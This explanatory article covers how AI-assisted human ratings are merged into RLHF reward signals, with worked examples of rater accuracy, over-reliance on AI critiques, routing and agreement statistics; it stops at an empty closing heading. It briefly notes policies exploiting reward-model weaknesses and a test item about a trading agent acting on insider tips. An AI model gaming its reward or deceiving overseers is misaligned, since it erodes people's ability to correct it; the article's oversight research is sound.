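# Aggregating AI-Assisted Human Judgments into Reward Signals

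## From an assisted judgment to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Paid raters compare or grade a sample of outputs, and developers use those judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. Those scores then guide the training of the first model. Raters increasingly work with an AI tool that points out possible flaws in the output. Several raters often judge the same item, so developers also have to merge their answers before training. Most merging methods are older than these AI tools and assume that raters make mistakes independently, which may not be true when the raters have all read the same AI-written comment.

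### The training pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard pipeline. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers that people wrote. Demonstrations are slow and expensive to produce, and for a quality such as tone or politeness there is no single correct answer. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and the later steps rely on this.

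The developers sample two or more outputs from the model for the same prompt, and a rater records which is better as a preference label. The developers train the reward model on many such labels. They usually build it by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with a small component that returns one number. Finally, they train the original model, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

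Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of outputs a and b, then

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model scores a at 2 and b at 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer a to b about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of a score.

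Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. If the rater in the example picks a, the adjustment moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater picks b, it moves them closer together, in a step about 2.7 times as large. The step is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the rater did not make, which is 0.27 when the rater picks a and 0.73 when the rater picks b. The gap that fits best also grows with the size of the majority that prefers a, whatever produced that majority. It is 1.10 when 75 raters in 100 prefer a and 2.94 when 95 in 100 do.

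Liu and colleagues write the objective of the last step as the average reward minus a penalty, which is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. Because the reward model only approximates what raters want, a policy trained without the penalty may drift towards outputs that exploit the reward model's weaknesses and score highly without being any better. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference labels, so the labels matter just as much there.

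Labels from a common source need care even without an AI tool. A rater who ranks four outputs supplies six pairwise comparisons, but these are not six separate pieces of evidence. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI scaled down the weight of each comparison according to how many came from the same prompt. Without such balancing, the reward model can overfit to the prompts. The same concern about separate evidence applies when five raters have read the same comment.

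RLHF is now one of several methods used to train a model after its initial training. Lambert places it beside instruction fine-tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. Human judgment is still needed where no such check exists. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs it gives to paid workers.

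### What an AI tool can show a rater

Many AI outputs have become too long or too difficult for a rater to check unaided. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) observes that outputs grow longer and more complex with every new model generation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even an expert lawyer would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted, so a single label would be prohibitively expensive. A second AI could point to a few lines that contain a flaw, and the lawyer could judge those lines quickly.

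An AI model that comments on another model's output in this way is a critic, and the text it shows the rater is a critique. Critiques are meant to help because confirming a bug that somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They fine-tuned language models on human-written critiques of short summaries, then asked raters to look for flaws in summaries with and without the models' critiques. Raters with critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead. OpenAI later applied the same principle to computer code with a critic called CriticGPT.

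Two details of the experiment matter when merging the results. Most of the flaws that assisted raters reported came directly from the model's critiques. The critic also had to produce a critique even when the summary was perfect, although a separate score could help decide whether to ask for one. Raters using such a critic cannot conclude that a summary is flawed just because it received a critique.

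A critique is only one thing a tool can show. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind whose output comes in separable layers. Given one sentence from an AI answer, it splits the sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and arrives at a verdict on the sentence. It runs up to 50 times on the same sentence, and the share of usable runs that agree with the most common verdict becomes its confidence score. Because the layers are separate, the researchers could choose which of them to put on a rater's screen:

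- *evidence only*: search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, with no conclusion attached;
- *reasoning*: an explanation of why each claim seems true or false;
- *a verdict*: accurate or inaccurate;
- *a confidence score*: for instance "low (65%)".

They also tried a debate format, with one write-up arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. Shi and colleagues adapted two further forms of help. In one, the rater sees up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, the task is broken into smaller questions. The model answers those it is confident about and leaves the rest to the rater, who can also edit the model's answers.

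In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the fact-checking project, Bridgers (2024) said that some of these presentations may help raters more but also lead them more. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that a rater who gets the answer and a persuasive explanation may defer to the AI every time. The choice of presentation also affects the merging stage, because five raters shown a verdict can all copy it, whereas raters shown evidence must each draw their own conclusion. All five would still see any misleading quotation in that evidence.

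### What raters hand in

Suppose an AI has written two versions of a short program. A rater might give a preference label, such as that the first version is better than the second, or a correctness verdict on whether the first version works. The rater might instead file a bug report, which is a claim that an output contains a specific flaw, usually with its location and severity. For example, the rater might write that line 14 fails when the input list is empty and that the fault is serious. One rater may file several bug reports or none.

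Raters often give more detailed labels than developers use in training. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters chose among "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported", "disputed" and "doesn't require attribution", and the researchers then counted everything except "accurate" as inaccurate. Raters who compare outputs may also say how much better one is, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep only which output the rater preferred. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3, after the benefit had shrunk at larger scale.

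Different kinds of label train different reward models. Preferences train a reward model through the Bradley-Terry formula. Correctness verdicts can train what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct and needs no second answer for comparison. A process reward model is trained on marks for each reasoning step, so a bug report that locates an error comes close to the label it needs. Saunders and colleagues also collected judgments of whether a given critique was valid and helpful, which turns a written bug report back into a yes-or-no question.

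Verdicts are the simplest judgments to merge because they have a correct answer. Preferences are harder because two raters who disagree about tone may both be reporting their tastes faithfully, in which case there is no true label. Bridgers gave this as one reason for studying fact-checking, where the truth is arguably more objective than in judgments of quality. Calculations about how often raters are "right" therefore apply to preferences only to the extent that one output is better by the standard the raters were given. Lists of bug reports are also harder to merge, because someone must decide whether two differently worded reports describe the same bug before counting votes on it.

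### Why several raters help

Consider a question with two possible answers and a rater who is right 70% of the time. Replace the rater with a committee of five, each also right 70% of the time, and take the majority answer. The majority is right when three, four or five of the members are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

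The total is 0.837, so the committee is right 83.7% of the time. Three raters would reach 78.4% and nine would reach 90.1%. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the general result that the majority approaches certainty as the group grows, as long as each voter is right more than half the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. If five raters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

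The multiplication in those three lines is valid only if the raters' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, one rater's mistake doesn't change the probability that another rater is mistaken. Under this condition, at least three raters must err independently on the same item to produce a wrong majority, so the majority is wrong less often than an individual rater. At the other extreme, if all five always gave the same answer, the committee would be right 70% of the time, the same as one rater alone.

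Real committees fall somewhere in between, even without AI tools. Jain and colleagues had unassisted raters check 1,918 sentences, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority answer was right 80.6% of the time. The majority of five independent raters, each right 75% of the time, would have been right 89.6% of the time. The researchers counted every tie as "inaccurate", which may explain part of the shortfall, but most of it more likely arises because some sentences are hard for everybody. When a claim is obscure or a web search turns up the wrong page, several raters make a mistake for the same reason, which is called a shared error. AI assistance adds a new source of shared errors.

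### The example panel

An invented panel of five raters and one critic can illustrate this numerically. Every item has a true label, say "flawed" or "sound", and the two are equally common. The critic gives a verdict on each item and is right 80% of the time, whichever label is true. All five raters see the verdict. Each rater has a 50% chance of copying it, and otherwise ignores it and judges alone with 70% accuracy. The raters decide separately whether to copy, and the judgments they make alone are independent of one another and of the critic's errors.

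The accuracy of a single assisted rater follows directly:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.75.

The critic has made every rater better, from 70% to 75%.

The panel is simpler than any real group of raters. Its members are as likely to copy the critic when it is wrong as when it is right, whereas a real rater might notice an absurd critique and reject it. All items are equally hard for a rater judging alone, so the panel leaves out the shared difficulty that probably held back the fact-checkers. The advantage is that the raters' errors are connected only through the verdict they have all seen.

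Without the critic, the majority of the five raters is right 83.7% of the time, as calculated above. Putting the assisted accuracy of 75% into the same formula gives 89.6%, an apparent gain of six points. But the formula requires the raters to be independent, and the assisted raters are not, because all five see the same wrong critique on the one item in five where the critic errs. The assisted majority may therefore be no more accurate than the unassisted one, even though each rater is more accurate.

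## How AI assistance changes the errors human raters make

Showing the critic's verdict to the example panel raises each rater's accuracy from 70% to 75% on average. Accuracy rises on items where the critic is right and falls on items where it is wrong. When the critic is right, a rater who copies it is always right and a rater who ignores it is right 70% of the time, so accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%. When the critic is wrong, a rater who copies it is always wrong, so accuracy is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. Without the verdict, accuracy is 70% on both kinds of item. Average accuracy rises because the critic is right on 80% of items. If it were right on fewer than 70%, copying it at the same rate would lower average accuracy.

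### Accuracy where the AI is right and where it is wrong

Shi and colleagues use q1 for human accuracy on items the AI gets right and q0 for accuracy on items it gets wrong. In the example panel, the AI's verdict raises q1 from 70% to 85% and lowers q0 from 70% to 35%. A fall in q0 is the sign of over-reliance, in which raters follow the AI's wrong advice when they would have done better alone. Detecting over-reliance requires unassisted ratings of the same items, because a low q0 by itself may only mean that the items the AI gets wrong are also hard for people.

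Two further quantities matter when combining human and AI answers. The opportunity is the share of all items on which the human is right and the AI is wrong, so using the human answer would correct an error. The risk is the share of all items on which the human is wrong and the AI is right, so using the human answer would introduce an error.

opportunity = P(AI wrong) × q0

risk = P(AI right) × (1 − q1)

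For one rater from the example panel, the four possible outcomes are as follows.

| Outcome | Rater works alone | Rater sees the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 68% |
| Rater right, critic wrong (opportunity) | 14% | 7% |
| Rater wrong, critic right (risk) | 24% | 12% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 13% |

An ideal chooser who sees both answers and always picks a correct one if there is one fails only when both are wrong. Its accuracy exceeds the AI's by the opportunity and the human's by the risk, so its gain over the better of the two is the smaller number, min(opportunity, risk). With the critic at 80%, the ideal chooser reaches 94% if the rater works alone and 87% if the rater has seen the verdict. Seeing the verdict makes the rater five points more accurate but lowers the highest accuracy that rater and critic could reach together by seven points.

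The last measure, excess joint error, compares how often both are wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were unrelated:

excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(human wrong) × P(AI wrong)

Excess joint error is the covariance between the rater's error and the AI's. It is 0.06 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0 for a rater working alone and 0.13 − 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.08 for a rater who sees the verdict. It also equals P(AI right) × P(AI wrong) × (q1 − q0), so for a given AI it depends only on the gap between q1 and q0. The gap can widen because q0 fell or because q1 rose, and only a fall in q0 means that assistance caused raters to lose correct answers. Excess joint error therefore needs to be read together with q0.

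### Help that contains an answer

Shi and colleagues measured these quantities on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers recruited 416 raters through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and collected at least three ratings of every item in each of three conditions: working alone, seeing candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, or working through smaller questions that Gemini 3 Flash had written and partly answered. They took the most common rating as the committee's answer.

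The candidate answers hardly changed the committees' average accuracy, which was 62.5% without them and 61.7% with them. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right.

Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all items. The committees were right on 36.7% of those items without assistance and 20.6% with it, so they could have corrected Sonnet on 0.347 × 0.367 = 12.7% of all items without assistance, but only 0.347 × 0.206 = 7.1% with it. Picking the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or the committee had it would have given 78.0% accuracy with the unassisted committees and about 72.4% with the assisted ones. The errors also overlapped more with assistance. Without it, the committee and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0% of items, compared with the 0.375 × 0.347 = 13.0% expected if their errors were unrelated.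 This excess of about 9 percentage points exists because some items are hard for both people and AI. With assistance, both were wrong on 27.6% of items, compared with an expected 13.3%, and the excess rose to about 14 points.

Gemini's smaller questions raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, so they would have passed an ordinary evaluation. But accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, and the opportunity to correct it shrank from 13.2% to about 8.0%. Some of the lost corrections concerned physical safety. When a detailed plan for the household robot was unsafe, unassisted committees recognised the danger 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for committees given candidate answers and 84.9% for those given the smaller questions.

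The candidate list often contained the correct answer, but raters still passed over it. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another candidate was correct, only 11% of raters' choices from the list went to the correct candidate in the deception task, and 16% in the reply-preference task, although the list did not show Sonnet's ranking. Perhaps the rationale attached to the favourite was more persuasive. The smaller questions left raters little to work out, at least on a set of cultural-knowledge questions, where Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers.

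In one item from the deception task, a trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips and then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The reference answer is that the report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. All three raters with candidate answers called it deceptive. Their stated confidence was 50%, 25% and 50%, lower than that of the unassisted raters, so they had doubts that a developer would miss by looking only at their unanimous votes.

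Assistance can also lead raters to make different mistakes from one another. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year fitted certain clues. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only its intermediate steps. Each of the three raters built on a different pre-filled fact and arrived at a different wrong director. Their disagreement would at least have been a sign to the developer that something was wrong.

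Jain and colleagues found a similar trade-off in fact-checking. They split raters into ten groups, showed nine of them different parts of the AI assistant's output, and compared the groups on the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident. Unassisted raters were right 71.3% of the time on sentences where the assistant's verdict was correct and 61.5% of the time where it was incorrect. Raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time where the verdict was correct. Where it was incorrect, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, with an accuracy of roughly 45%, inferred from their overall accuracy of 69.8%.

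Raters still over-relied on the assistant when its full output included a confidence score, even though the score was low for all these sentences. They also over-relied on it when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score. When they saw only the verdict, their accuracy on the assistant's mistakes fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. In another experiment, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to the hourly rate for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

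### Whether the comparison is fair

Shi and colleagues ran their three conditions as separate studies, and it is unclear from their records whether raters were assigned at random, so the groups could have differed from the start. In the household-robot task, 11 people gave all the unassisted ratings, about 175 each, while 43 people gave the ratings with smaller questions. A few unusually careful people could explain part of the difference on that task. But a gap in skill would not easily explain the overall result, because weaker raters should do worse both where the AI was right and where it was wrong. These raters did worse where it was wrong and better where it was right, as they would if they were copying it.

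The researchers also report two faults in their own data. Ratings collected before their platform existed were not labeled as assisted or unassisted, and the software counted them as unassisted. On one set of factual questions, this gave the unassisted committees 7.26 ratings per question, compared with about 3.15 for the assisted committees. Larger committees have an advantage unrelated to assistance. If raters are independent and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of seven is right 87.4% of the time, nine points more than a majority of three. The extra ratings reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed them.

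The other fault was in the program that read the raters' answers. The questions on cultural knowledge required four true-or-false judgments, and the program accepted them in only one format. It silently dropped 25.8% of the unassisted ratings but only 0.08% of the ratings from the form with smaller questions, because that form forced raters to use the accepted format. The dropped ratings explained most of that form's apparent advantage on the dataset. Both problems can occur in any comparison of assisted and unassisted labels, and neither is visible in the average accuracy.

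### Help that leaves the conclusion to the rater

Only one of the nine assisted groups in the fact-checking experiment was significantly more accurate overall than the unassisted group. Raters in that group saw only the search results and quotations, and they were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters. Jain and colleagues found that the gain came from the sentences the assistant had judged correctly. On the sentences it had judged incorrectly, the group was slightly more accurate than unassisted raters, but the difference was not statistically significant.

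The format with selected quotations did no harm, perhaps because a quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference. A debate between two opposing write-ups also made no significant difference, perhaps because it had twice as much text as the next longest format and some raters ignored it.

The table shows the main results. The fact-checking figures are for individual raters on sentences where the AI was unsure, and the other figures are for committees on all items, so the useful comparison is between the two numbers in each cell.

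| Task and help shown | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking: evidence only | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% |
| Fact-checking: evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 71.3% → 86% | 61.5% → about 45% |
| Safety tasks: candidate answers | 76.3% → 83.6% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Safety tasks: smaller questions, partly answered | 77.8% → 89.3% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

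Excess joint error rose even in the evidence-only group, from about 0.02 to about 0.04, because q1 increased more than q0. The raters made no more mistakes than before on the sentences that the assistant got wrong, but those sentences accounted for a larger share of their mistakes.

The two sets of experiments disagree less about assistance than their headline results suggest. Both formats that Shi and colleagues tested showed raters the model's answers, and fact-checkers who saw answers with reasons behaved in much the same way. No rater in the safety tasks received evidence alone. The assistants in those tasks also had no web search, although the standalone models used it on the factual and cultural questions. That probably contributed to the largest loss, a fall of 26.3 points on the factual questions when raters saw candidate answers. It is uncertain whether evidence would work as well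 outside fact-checking, since raters can check a claim about chemistry against a web page but can't look up which of two replies a user preferred.

The benefit of evidence also disappeared as the raters gained practice. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round of experiments to 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of raters. In that later round, evidence no longer made a significant difference on the sentences where the AI was unsure, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, now reduced accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A tool's measured effect on new raters may therefore not hold for the same people some months later.

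### Choosing between the human answer and the AI's

Both teams also tried routing, which means using the human answer for some items and the AI's answer for the rest. Even fairly weak human judgment can help here. Shi and colleagues calculated that an ideal router could reach 78.1% to 79.1% accuracy on their test items by choosing between one of the two models and unassisted human committees, compared with 74.9% by choosing between the two models. The committees were less accurate than either model, but their mistakes overlapped less with a model's than the two models' mistakes did with each other.

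In fact-checking, Jain and colleagues raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% by accepting the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and using the raters' majority answer otherwise. The rule sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences (14.6%) to the raters. On those sentences, the unassisted majority was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

With raters who had seen evidence, routing reached 91.3%. But the researchers had opened that experiment to everyone who had taken part before, and they acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement. The later round supports this explanation, since routing reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence. Routing itself still helped, but the evidence added almost nothing.

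On the safety tasks, Shi and colleagues tested routing with 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. The routed answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources. This figure understates the loss, because for each combination it uses the routing rule that did best on the test items.

Routing succeeded in fact-checking but not on the safety tasks, and several differences help explain why. Routing needs a confidence score that separates the AI's correct answers from its mistakes. In fact-checking, the score came from up to 50 runs on a single kind of task, and the AI's accuracy rose steadily with it. On the safety tasks, the researchers drew five answers per item and fitted each rule to several very different tasks at once. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher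 for the correct one about 73% of the time and Gemini's about 68%, compared with 50% by chance.

On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet also gave the same wrong answer in every sample on 39 items that the human committee got right. The rule that compared consistency kept Sonnet's answer on all 39, because a router that relies on the AI's uncertainty can't recover a human correction when the AI is consistently wrong. With Gemini, one fitted rule chose the AI's answer on every item, so it missed all 418 available human corrections.

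Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported its accuracy, which tends to make a rule look slightly better than it would on new data. By contrast, the rules for the safety tasks came from separate training items, and two of the eight datasets contributed no training items.

Routing did not undo the harm from assistance. On items that Sonnet got wrong, routed answers were 7.2 points less accurate when raters had seen candidate answers than when they were unassisted. The smaller questions also made raters more confident, so the router chose those raters' answers more often.

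### Pre-filled answers and the effort of disagreeing

Many labelling jobs give the rater a finished answer to approve or correct. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Each person saw ten tables, with one figure to check for each. The researchers scored the last seven, of which four had an incorrect figure.

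A random half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. People who had to type made fewer corrections. They missed more of the wrong figures (a lower q0) but also rejected fewer of the right ones (a higher q1). These changes roughly cancelled out, with accuracy at 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the participants' characteristics. The small amount of extra work still shifted errors towards agreement with the AI, and a bug-report form may do the same if rejecting a critique takes a paragraph of explanation and accepting it takes one click.

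In the same experiment, participants with a more favourable attitude to AI missed more of the AI's wrong figures and were less accurate overall. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the attitude survey. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no consistent effect. Showing participants three wrong figures at the start did not make them noticeably more suspicious of the seven that followed.

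Participants caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that were wrong under the reporting rules, which they had to understand and apply. A committee could easily outvote one member who overlooked swapped digits, but if most members accept an error because they do not understand the rule, voting makes the result worse.

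Every group in Beck and colleagues' experiment worked with a suggested figure, so the experiment can show how the design of the form changes errors but not whether pre-filling the answer was a good idea.

### Assistance that reduced shared mistakes

The evidence so far suggests that showing several people the same AI output makes them err on the same cases. Two randomised experiments on cancer diagnosis found the opposite. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital to judge whether lung scans showed a malignant growth. Some trainees had help from an AI system that marked the growth and estimated the probability of cancer. The system was right on 25 of the 30 test scans.

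In one of the experiments, a group of 80 trainees had the AI's help on scans 1 to 15 and none on scans 16 to 30. On the unaided scans they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a control group that never had help. They also shared fewer errors. When a trainee in the group with early assistance misread a scan, an average of 18.4 others in that group had misread it too, compared with 31.9 in the control group.

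Part of that fall is automatic, because raters who make fewer errors also have fewer errors in common. The accuracy of three-person committees allows a fairer comparison. In the control group, a majority of three was right on 82.1% of scans, but would have been right on 87.4% if the members had the same individual accuracy and made independent errors. Voting therefore added 4.3 points to the accuracy of a single trainee, about 45% of the 9.6 points it would have added with independent errors. After early assistance, it added 5.5 of a possible 8.1 points, or about 68%.

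In the other experiment, the timing of the help made a large difference. Trainees who had the AI on screen for all 30 scans obtained 76% of the potential gain from voting, and trainees who never had it obtained 35%. A third group, who saw the AI's annotations only during a short training workshop, were individually more accurate than those with no help but obtained 26% of the potential gain. According to He and colleagues, the workshop may have led them all to approach the scans in the same way. Raters trained on AI-labelled examples could have the same problem, even if they work without the AI.

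The shared tool most likely made errors less alike when it was on screen because the unaided trainees were already making the same mistakes. Certain scans misled nearly everyone. The AI corrected many of those mistakes, and the trainees often rejected its classification when it was wrong (67% of the time with help on every scan but no AI in training). The example panel cannot produce this result, because it assumes that raters who work alone have no errors in common. For real raters, the effect of a critique depends on how many shared errors it removes as well as how many it adds. The trainees were novices who could always see the scan and stood to win a prize for accuracy, so the finding may not carry over to experienced raters reading a long critique of a long document.

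### Choices when collecting the labels

One way to preserve the human corrections that later merging depends on is to ask raters for a judgment before showing them any advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this step reduced over-reliance, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing it, but neither team did so. If developers store both answers, they can use the first as an unassisted label and see how each rater's answer changed on each item. The method takes more time, and raters who know that help is coming may put less effort into the first answer.

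The fact-checking results favour showing raters evidence rather than verdicts, at least when the raters are new to the task. The same approach could extend to code, where an AI critic might supply a test that makes the program fail and let the rater decide whether the failure matters. For questions of tone or taste, there may be no evidence to show, and it is then safer not to show raters the AI's preference.

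Whatever the format, to tell whether q0 has fallen, a developer needs a group of raters who work without the AI's help, chosen at random from the same pool and rating at the same time. Both groups should have the same number of ratings per item and enter their answers in the same way, which would avoid the two data faults in the safety study. The comparison also needs more items than one might expect, because only items with a known answer that the AI got wrong can be used to estimate q0. In the example panel, the critic would err on about 200 of 1,000 items with known answers. With one rating per item, the standard error of q0 would be a little over three points in each group. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 70% to 35%, but a fall of five points could easily be missed.

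A further option is to keep the AI's answer away from the raters altogether and combine it with theirs afterwards. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple procedure for doing this. One person and the AI judge an item independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. With raters who are right 70% of the time alone and a critic that is right 80% of the time, the final answer is correct in three situations:

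- the first rater and the critic are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.560
- only the first rater is right, and the second rater agrees: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098
- only the critic is right, and the second rater agrees with it: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168

The total accuracy is 82.6%. The second rater is needed on 38% of items, so each item takes 1.38 human judgments on average. A majority vote of three unassisted raters would be right 78.4% of the time and would take an average of 2.42 judgments per item, even if the third rater voted only when the first two disagreed.

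Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on six existing datasets that covered skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of criminal rearrest. It was between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. In all six datasets, however, it was less accurate than the machine alone. Given the machine's higher accuracy, the human judgments overlapped with its judgments too much to improve on them. The procedure therefore suits work where a person must approve every decision, or where the machine is about as accurate as the raters.

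It also depends on the raters not having seen the AI's answer. If both raters in the example had read the critic's verdict and copied it half the time, each would be more accurate than before, but the first rater would also agree with the critic more often. The first rater and the critic would both be wrong on 13% of all items, and no second rater would look at those items. The final answer would then be right 80.7% of the time, barely better than the critic's own 80%.

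## What agreement between raters shows, and what it does not

The hybrid confirmation tree accepts an answer when a person and an AI agree on it. Developers also judge labels by how often raters agree with each other, because most labelling projects have no correct answers to compare the labels with. This works when raters are independent, because accurate raters agree more often than inaccurate ones. But raters who have read the same critique may agree because they copied it.

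### Correcting for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand but can look better than it is. Two people who tossed coins to choose between "flawed" and "sound" would agree on half of the items. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept their own overall rate of "flawed" labels but assigned them at random. If both raters call half the items flawed, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

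Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The developer decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. For unordered labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For a severity score from 1 to 5, the developer can use the squared distance, so that a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement between 1 and 2. Basic kappa counts both disagreements equally, though there is a weighted version.

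Alpha also works with missing ratings and any number of raters, because it uses whatever pairs of ratings each item has. An item with only one rating has no pairs and is excluded. Alpha therefore suits most paid rating work, in which each person sees a small part of the data. Basic kappa suits data in which the same two raters labelled every item.

Rare labels make kappa hard to compare between datasets. Suppose two independent raters each give the right label 90% of the time, whether or not the output is flawed. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. If half of the outputs are flawed, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are flawed, each rater reports a flaw on 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of items. Chance agreement is then 0.14² + 0.86² = 75.9%, and kappa drops to 0.25, although the raters are just as accurate.

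The low kappa does show that a single reported flaw deserves little trust, since only 4.5 of every 14 flaws that one of these raters reports are real. But the drop in kappa is not evidence about the raters' skill. A critic that prompts raters to report more flaws can change kappa in the same way, so developers should publish the raw agreement and the share of "flawed" labels alongside kappa. Preference labels suffer less from this problem because, if the two outputs appear in random order, each position wins about half the time and chance agreement stays near 50%.

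### Agreement on the example panel

Shared errors can raise agreement even when nobody uses an AI tool. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim et al., 2026), two linguistics students decided which sentences in each TED talk expressed an evaluation. The students' kappa for talks about entertainment was among the highest of the eleven subjects. When the researchers added an experienced linguist's labels and calculated alpha for all three people, entertainment was among the lowest. The students had probably misjudged the same sentences, but the figures are rough because the linguist labelled only 40 sentences per subject.

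Two unassisted raters in the example panel, each right 70% of the time, agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of items. The two labels are equally common, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.16.

Assisted raters are right 85% of the time when the critic is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong, so their agreement has two parts:

- critic right: 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745
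- critic wrong: 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545

Overall, they agree on 0.8 × 0.745 + 0.2 × 0.545 = 70.5% of items, and kappa is 0.41. On a common verbal scale for kappa, agreement has improved from "slight" to "moderate".

Some of this improvement came from the critic making the raters more accurate. But two independent raters who were each right 75% of the time would have a kappa of only 0.25. The remaining 0.16 comes from the raters copying the same critic. When the critic is wrong and two assisted raters agree, their shared answer is wrong more than three quarters of the time.

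A developer who assumed the raters were independent would also overestimate their accuracy. For two independent raters with the same accuracy a, and two equally common labels, kappa equals (2a − 1)². From a kappa of 0.41, the developer would therefore conclude that each rater is right 82% of the time, when the true figure is 75%.

### Raters who saw suggested labels

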